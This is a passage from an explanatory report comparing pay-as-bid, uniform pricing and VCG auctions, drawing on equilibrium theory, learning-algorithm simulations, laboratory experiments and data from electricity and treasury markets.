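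A budget limit can leave a bidder without a dominant strategy under VCG, and the guarantee of efficiency then no longer holds. Suppose a bidder values each of two units at 10 but can spend only 12. If the two highest rival bids are 9 and 3, the first unit costs it 3 and the second costs 9. It can just afford both, so its second bid should be above 9. If the rival bids are 8 and 8, it can afford only one unit, so its second bid should be below 8. No second bid is right in both cases, and the bidder can't know which case applies.

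A hard budget is an extreme case of a *wealth effect*, in which paying for one thing reduces the willingness to pay for another. Mild wealth effects do less damage. If each dollar spent on the first unit lowered the bidder's willingness to pay for a second by two cents, a first-unit price between $0 and $10 would change the right second bid by at most 20 cents.

Budgets also make efficiency harder to define, since a bidder may value a unit highly but be unable to pay for it. Kroll and colleagues use *liquid welfare*, which counts each bidder's expected value only up to its budget. In their model, each budget limits a bidder's average spending, and each bidder names one price. Pay-as-bid then guarantees exactly 46% of the best possible liquid welfare. Uniform pricing guarantees the same share under their limit on overbidding, so pay-as-bid loses its advantage in worst-case efficiency.

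VCG can also lose its advantage. Kroll and colleagues cite a result by Voudouris on auctions for advertising positions on a web page. When bidders have budgets and use fixed bids, the worst equilibrium achieves half the maximum liquid welfare under VCG and under the first-price and second-price rules used to sell such positions.

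## What do simulations, laboratory experiments and real markets show?

The equilibrium results describe traders who have already found their best bids. Real traders have to search for these bids by trial and error and may never find them. Researchers have studied this search in simulations with learning programs and in laboratory experiments with volunteers, and have looked for its results in the records of real auctions.

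### Sellers that learn from past bids

Caragiannis and colleagues simulate sellers that choose their bids with Hedge, a standard learning algorithm. Each seller starts by giving every whole-number bid the same probability. After each auction, the seller calculates what every possible bid would have earned against its rivals' actual bids, and shifts probability towards the better ones. Hedge is a *no-regret* algorithm, so in the long run a seller earns on average at least as much as any single fixed bid would have.

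In the market with four zero-cost sellers of capacity 0.3 and a cap of 800, the uniform price quickly settles at the cap. Under pay-as-bid, the price follows the undercutting cycle described earlier. It first climbs close to 800, then drifts down towards the theoretical lower bound of 266, jumps back up and starts to fall again.

Pay-as-bid is also cheaper in the simulation of the three-seller market with a cap of 900, even though uniform pricing has an equilibrium at 300 and every pay-as-bid equilibrium costs at least 374.5. This happens because the sellers have trouble finding the cheap uniform-price equilibrium. The outcome Hedge reaches under uniform pricing depends heavily on its starting point and on chance.

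Caragiannis and colleagues report that the average price is consistently and significantly lower under pay-as-bid. But they show this in graphs without giving the averages, and they don't simulate VCG.

In the four-seller market, a seller that always bids 800 earns at least 80, so a no-regret seller must average at least 80 in the long run. The buyer therefore pays at least 320 on average, and this lower limit equals the equilibrium price under pay-as-bid.

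There is no comparable upper limit. Suppose the four bids always moved together, within a step of one another, and the sellers took turns making the highest one. By our calculation, the common price could be 800 for 71% of the time and vary between 647 and 800 for the rest, so that each seller earned 194 on average and had no regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have earned more. The buyer would then pay about 776. This cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium, because sellers randomise independently, but learners who react to the same history may well move together.

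The simulated sellers didn't get stuck at such high prices. Caragiannis and colleagues leave price guarantees for no-regret sellers to future research, and our example suggests that a useful guarantee would have to rely on more than the absence of regret.

### Do learning bidders all bid the same price?

Galgana and Golrezaei simulate learning bidders in a sale. High revenue in a sale corresponds to a low bill in procurement. Three or five bidders repeat the same auction 100,000 times, with values drawn at random between 0 and 1. The uniform price is the lowest winning bid, and bidders may not bid above their values. The table shows median results from 50 trials with bids in steps of 0.05, and expresses revenue as a percentage of the highest possible total value.

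| Units | Bidders | Revenue, pay-as-bid | Revenue, uniform price | Highest ÷ lowest winning bid, pay-as-bid | Highest ÷ lowest winning bid, uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 70% | 50% | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 82% | 80% | – | – |
| 5 | 3 | 68% | 62% | 1.07 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 5 | 82% | 81% | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 3 | 70% | 60% | 1.09 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 5 | 83% | 81% | 1.06 | 1.28 |

Pay-as-bid raises more revenue in every row, but the first two rows give reason for caution. With one unit for sale, the lowest winning bid is the winner's own bid, so the two rules are identical. The 20-point gap in the first row must come from chance or from differences between the learning programs.

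The small differences with five bidders therefore mean little, and one of them reverses when bids move in steps of 0.1. Pay-as-bid's lead with three bidders and several units is more convincing, at 6 to 10 points for both step sizes. Pay-as-bid also wastes between 1% and 2% of the value when there are several units, compared with at most 1% under uniform pricing.

The winning bids under pay-as-bid end up about one step apart. The bidders have learned to bid close to the market-clearing price, as the European Commission predicts.

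### What the learners can see

A seller using Hedge needs to know its rivals' bids after every auction, but sellers in real markets often know much less. In *Learning to Bid in FCR Markets*, Potfer, Wan and Gruet (2026) study the European market for frequency containment reserve, the power that steadies the grid in the first seconds after a sudden imbalance. Sellers in this market see only the clearing price and the quantity they sold.

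With so little information, learning is slow under either rule. Galgana and Golrezaei find that under pay-as-bid, a bidder's total regret over T auctions grows roughly like T^(2/3), and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. They give a worse rate, T^(3/4), for uniform pricing, but *Comparing Uniform Price and Discriminatory Multi-Unit Auctions through Regret Minimization* (2025) cites a newer algorithm that achieves T^(2/3) there too. At that rate, halving the average regret per auction takes eight times as many auctions, so a bidder in a daily auction would need eight years to halve its first-year average.

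The information that bidders receive can also affect which rule is cheaper. For a single object, pay-as-bid is the first-price auction and VCG is the second-price auction. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) finds that learning algorithms in first-price auctions can drift into very low bids without being programmed to collude. The seller may then earn much less than in a second-price auction. In procurement, the equivalent would be a pay-as-bid price well above the VCG price. Announcing the winning bid after each auction makes the bidders more competitive again.

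Much of the research on this effect uses *Q-learning* programs, which estimate the value of each bid from their own past results. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cautions that a similar earlier finding, by Banchio and Skrzypacz, comes entirely from such programs. The software that dominates major advertising platforms solves the different problem of spreading a fixed budget over many auctions. Q-learning studies also don't always find pay-as-bid worse. Caragiannis and colleagues cite two electricity simulations with Q-learning sellers in which uniform pricing led to higher prices than pay-as-bid.

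Learning programs may also overlook ways to raise prices. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated power markets, shows that programs that learn independently can miss a more profitable strategy if reaching it requires several of them to change together or their profits to fall first. Experienced power traders might find such a strategy, so a low simulated price isn't a safe forecast for a real market.

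*What Format for Multi-Unit Multiple-Bid Auctions?* describes one of the few simulations that include all three rules. The rules perform about equally well at most levels of competition. When competition is weak, their ranking depends on whether the bidders are alike. That fits the theory, in which the largest price differences appear when the buyer can't do without one of the sellers.

### VCG payments on Swiss bids

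Switzerland's grid operator buys reserve power in a weekly pay-as-bid auction. Sessa and colleagues took the actual bids from week 46 of 2014, when the operator bought 623 megawatts of three kinds of reserve, and calculated what it would have paid under VCG. Karaca and colleagues later added a core-selecting rule to the comparison. The table gives the total payments in millions of Swiss francs.

| Bids used | Pay-as-bid | Core-selecting | VCG |
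|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 2.29 | 2.44 | 2.53 |
| Actual bids reduced by 10% | 2.06 | – | 2.28 |
| Reduced bids, fixed quantities | 2.06 | – | 7.97 |

The first row understates the case for VCG, because the plants chose these bids knowing they would be paid what they bid. Under VCG, they would have had a reason to bid their costs. Sessa and colleagues don't know those costs, so they assume the costs were 10% below the bids. On that assumption, VCG would have cost 2.28 million francs, slightly less than the 2.29 million the operator paid.

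This result depends on the assumed mark-up. VCG costs about 10% more than pay-as-bid on any set of these bids, so it would have saved money only if the plants had bid more than about 10% above cost. The calculation also assumes that every plant adds the same percentage. If mark-ups differed, VCG might have selected different plants.

The last row is more worrying. In the real auction, the operator can replace a missing plant fairly cheaply by buying less in the weekly auction and more in later daily ones. When Sessa and colleagues fix the quantities for the week, the same plants win, but the VCG bill more than triples. A small change in what the operator may substitute can therefore matter far more than the sellers' mark-ups.

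Karaca and colleagues also compare VCG with *locational marginal pricing*, the version of uniform pricing that sets a separate price at each point of the network when power lines are full. On three standard test networks with truthful bids, VCG costs between 1% and 4% more. In one of these networks, limiting the flow on two lines raises the difference to 10%. But only VCG gives sellers a reason to bid truthfully, so fairly modest mark-ups under locational pricing could make it the more expensive of the two.

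### Volunteers in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign each volunteer a value for each unit, so they know exactly how far bids depart from values. Engelmann and Grimm (2007), in *Bidding Behavior in Multi–Unit Auctions*, use a design that matches the first two-bidder example in the previous section, where each bidder values the two units equally. In theory, VCG and pay-as-bid raise equal revenue, while demand reduction could leave the seller with nothing under uniform pricing.

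Bidders reduced their demand under uniform pricing. But with sealed bids, uniform pricing and pay-as-bid did not differ significantly in revenue or efficiency. Substantial overbidding raised average revenue above the equilibrium prediction under both rules.

Engelmann and Grimm also ran an open version of uniform pricing, in which the price rises until only two bids remain. It produced significantly lower revenue and efficiency. A bidder can stop bidding on one unit at the start, which invites the other bidder to do the same and end the auction at a price near zero. The choice between open and sealed bidding affected revenue much more than the payment rule did.

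In a pay-as-bid auction, a bidder who values both units equally should in theory submit two identical bids, but volunteers spread their two bids further apart than in any other format. Engelmann and Grimm suggest that people enjoy winning something and therefore bid too much on the first unit. Unequal bids can give a unit to someone who values it less than another bidder does, so pay-as-bid may be less efficient here than theory predicts.

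Volunteers didn't consistently bid truthfully under VCG, although doing so was a dominant strategy. They overbid less in an open version designed by Lawrence Ausubel, in which the price rises and a bidder wins a unit at the current price as soon as the rivals no longer want all the remaining units. Some volunteers tried to collude by dropping out early, but this failed because the rival still had a reason to keep bidding.

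Engelmann and Grimm mention related experiments with similar results. John List and David Lucking-Reiley sold sports cards to real collectors in two-unit auctions and found more demand reduction under uniform pricing than under VCG. When David Porter and Roumen Vragov repeated the experiment in a laboratory, bids differed substantially from bidders' values under both rules, though bidders reduced demand more under uniform pricing.

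In the best-known experiment on electricity, Rassenti, Smith and Wilson (2003, *Discriminatory Price Auctions in Electricity Markets*) found that prices were steadier but higher under pay-as-bid than under uniform pricing.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that pay-as-bid weakly dominates uniform pricing, because the theorem compares only the worst equilibria. Human sellers may be better than the Hedge algorithm at finding a low-price equilibrium under uniform pricing, or worse at exploiting their market power.

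Under pay-as-bid, all sellers learn to add a mark-up, even where none has much market power, because a seller that bids its cost makes no profit. The theorem doesn't cover this learning phase, or the tacit cooperation that can develop when the same sellers compete repeatedly.

The Hedge simulations, which hold demand constant, produce the opposite result, with pay-as-bid prices cycling and uniform prices barely moving. When demand varies, an expensive plant that runs for an hour raises the uniform price of every unit sold in that hour. Under pay-as-bid, it raises only the price of its own units, unless other sellers expected it to run and bid higher.

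### Estimates from treasury auctions

Governments have used both rules to sell debt, but simply comparing revenues can be misleading because interest rates and demand for bonds change constantly. Economists therefore try to infer what bidders would have done under another rule.

*Mechanism Choice and Strategic Bidding in Divisible Good Auctions* (Hortacsu and McAdams, 2010) studies Turkish treasury auctions, which used pay-as-bid. The data include bids but not bidders' values, so the paper estimates the values from the bids. To see how a bid can reveal a value, suppose a bidder offers 40 for a unit. From other bids, we estimate that this offer had a 40% chance of winning, and that raising it by 1 would have raised that chance by one percentage point.

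Raising the bid from 40 to 41 would have cost the bidder 0.4 on average, because it would have paid 1 more whenever it won. The bidder would also have gained (v − 40)/100 on average from winning more often, where v is its value. If 40 was the best bid, the cost and the gain must be equal, so v is 80. In practice, the data give only upper and lower bounds on the values.

Hortacsu and McAdams conclude that switching to uniform pricing or VCG would not have raised revenue significantly. The bidders' expected surplus would have grown by at most 0.02 percent. Such a small gain implies that they had little market power. The result is good evidence about a competitive treasury auction, but weak evidence about an electricity auction when the grid can't meet demand without one company's plants.

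It also depends on the assumption that bidders respond optimally to one another. The experiments give some reason to doubt this, although professional bond dealers have more practice and more money at stake than the volunteers in the experiments.

Estimates from other countries are also close to zero or conflicting. A World Economic Forum overview (2015) reports that some studies find pay-as-bid slightly better, others find uniform pricing slightly better, and others find no significant difference. Hortacsu (2012) reports that revenue was higher under uniform pricing when the US Treasury switched to it in the 1990s, but the difference was not statistically significant. He warns against applying one market's results to another.

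### Would sellers simply bid the clearing price?

In a statement that Caragiannis and colleagues quote, the European Commission predicted that producers would bid the expected clearing price under pay-as-bid. It also claimed that pay-as-bid "would not provide cheaper prices" and that uniform pricing "reveals the true costs of energy". An expert panel led by Alfred Kahn had similarly argued in California around 2000 that a switch to pay-as-bid would not lower consumer prices.

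The evidence mostly supports the first claim. Learning bidders converge on nearly identical winning bids, and so do sellers in pure pay-as-bid equilibria. The volunteers who spread their bids are an exception.

The clearing price itself depends on the payment rule, so the second claim doesn't follow from the first. In the market with four equal sellers, low bids keep the uniform price at 800. Under pay-as-bid, the low bidders instead raise their bids towards the price they expect, as the Commission says. This gives the high bidder a reason to undercut them, so the price starts to fall and pay-as-bid becomes cheaper than uniform pricing in this market.

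Still, the Commission's conclusion is right for many markets. Both rules led to a price of 3 in the opening example, and they give the same expected payments when two identical sellers don't know whether demand will be high or low. The estimated differences in treasury auctions are also small, and the electricity experiment suggests that pay-as-bid could even raise prices.

*PowerZooJax* (2026) includes a simulated power market with locational prices, in which generators use reinforcement learning to choose their bids. If they bid truthfully, the generators would earn a total of £6,900 a day. With the bids they learn, they earn £395,000 a day, about two-thirds of what they would get by always bidding the maximum allowed. Their bids clearly don't reveal their costs. However, the simulation doesn't include pay-as-bid, so it gives no reason to think that switching to it would help.

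A better argument for uniform pricing concerns forecasting. *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* notes that pay-as-bid can favour firms that are better at predicting the market. A small wind farm that overestimates the market price and bids too high sells nothing, even if its power is the cheapest, and a more expensive plant runs instead. Under uniform pricing, a small producer can bid its cost without having to forecast the price.

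In 2001, England and Wales replaced a uniform-price electricity pool with trading arrangements under which generators received the prices they had agreed or bid. Wholesale prices fell around this time, but it is unclear how much the change in pricing contributed, because the government had also made the large generators sell plants to competitors and there was plenty of spare capacity.

The economists Joanne Evans and Richard Green analysed monthly prices from 1996 to 2002 and found support for two conflicting explanations for the fall in prices. One is that greater competition and spare capacity lowered them. The other is that generators had been tacitly colluding and stopped a few months before the reform because they knew it was coming, in which case the reform did lower prices. Even then, the payment rule was only one of several things that changed.

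### Which rules do markets use today?

Wholesale electricity markets and government debt auctions mostly use different pricing rules. Uniform pricing is standard in wholesale electricity, although Iran opened its market with pay-as-bid in 2003. In 2000, the US federal regulator tried without success to introduce a hybrid in California that would have applied pay-as-bid only to bids above $150 per megawatt-hour.

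Payment rules vary more in markets for reserve and balancing power. The European market that Potfer and colleagues study pays one price per country, and these prices are equal unless limits on cross-border exchange bind. The Swiss auction in the VCG comparison used pay-as-bid, as did several European balancing markets that Karaca and colleagues mentioned in 2018.

Pay-as-bid has been the more common rule in treasury auctions. A 1997 survey by Leonardo Bartolini and Carlo Cottarelli found it in 39 of 42 countries. In a later survey of 48 countries, 24 used pay-as-bid, 9 used uniform pricing and 9 used both. The United States uses uniform pricing, as does the European Union when it auctions carbon permits. According to Galgana and Golrezaei, the EU does so largely because it seems fairer for everyone to pay the same price. In their simulations, however, experienced bidders all pay nearly the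 same price under pay-as-bid too, which weakens this argument.

VCG is much rarer. Karaca and colleagues call its use in real commerce "rare at best" and attribute this to its vulnerability to collusion and to bidders using false names. Sessa and colleagues say variants of VCG have worked in Facebook's advertising auctions and the 2012 British spectrum auction, though the spectrum auction adjusted the payments to keep them in the core. None of these sources names an electricity or treasury market that uses pure VCG payments, so the evidence on how VCG would perform there still comes from recalculated bids and small experiments.
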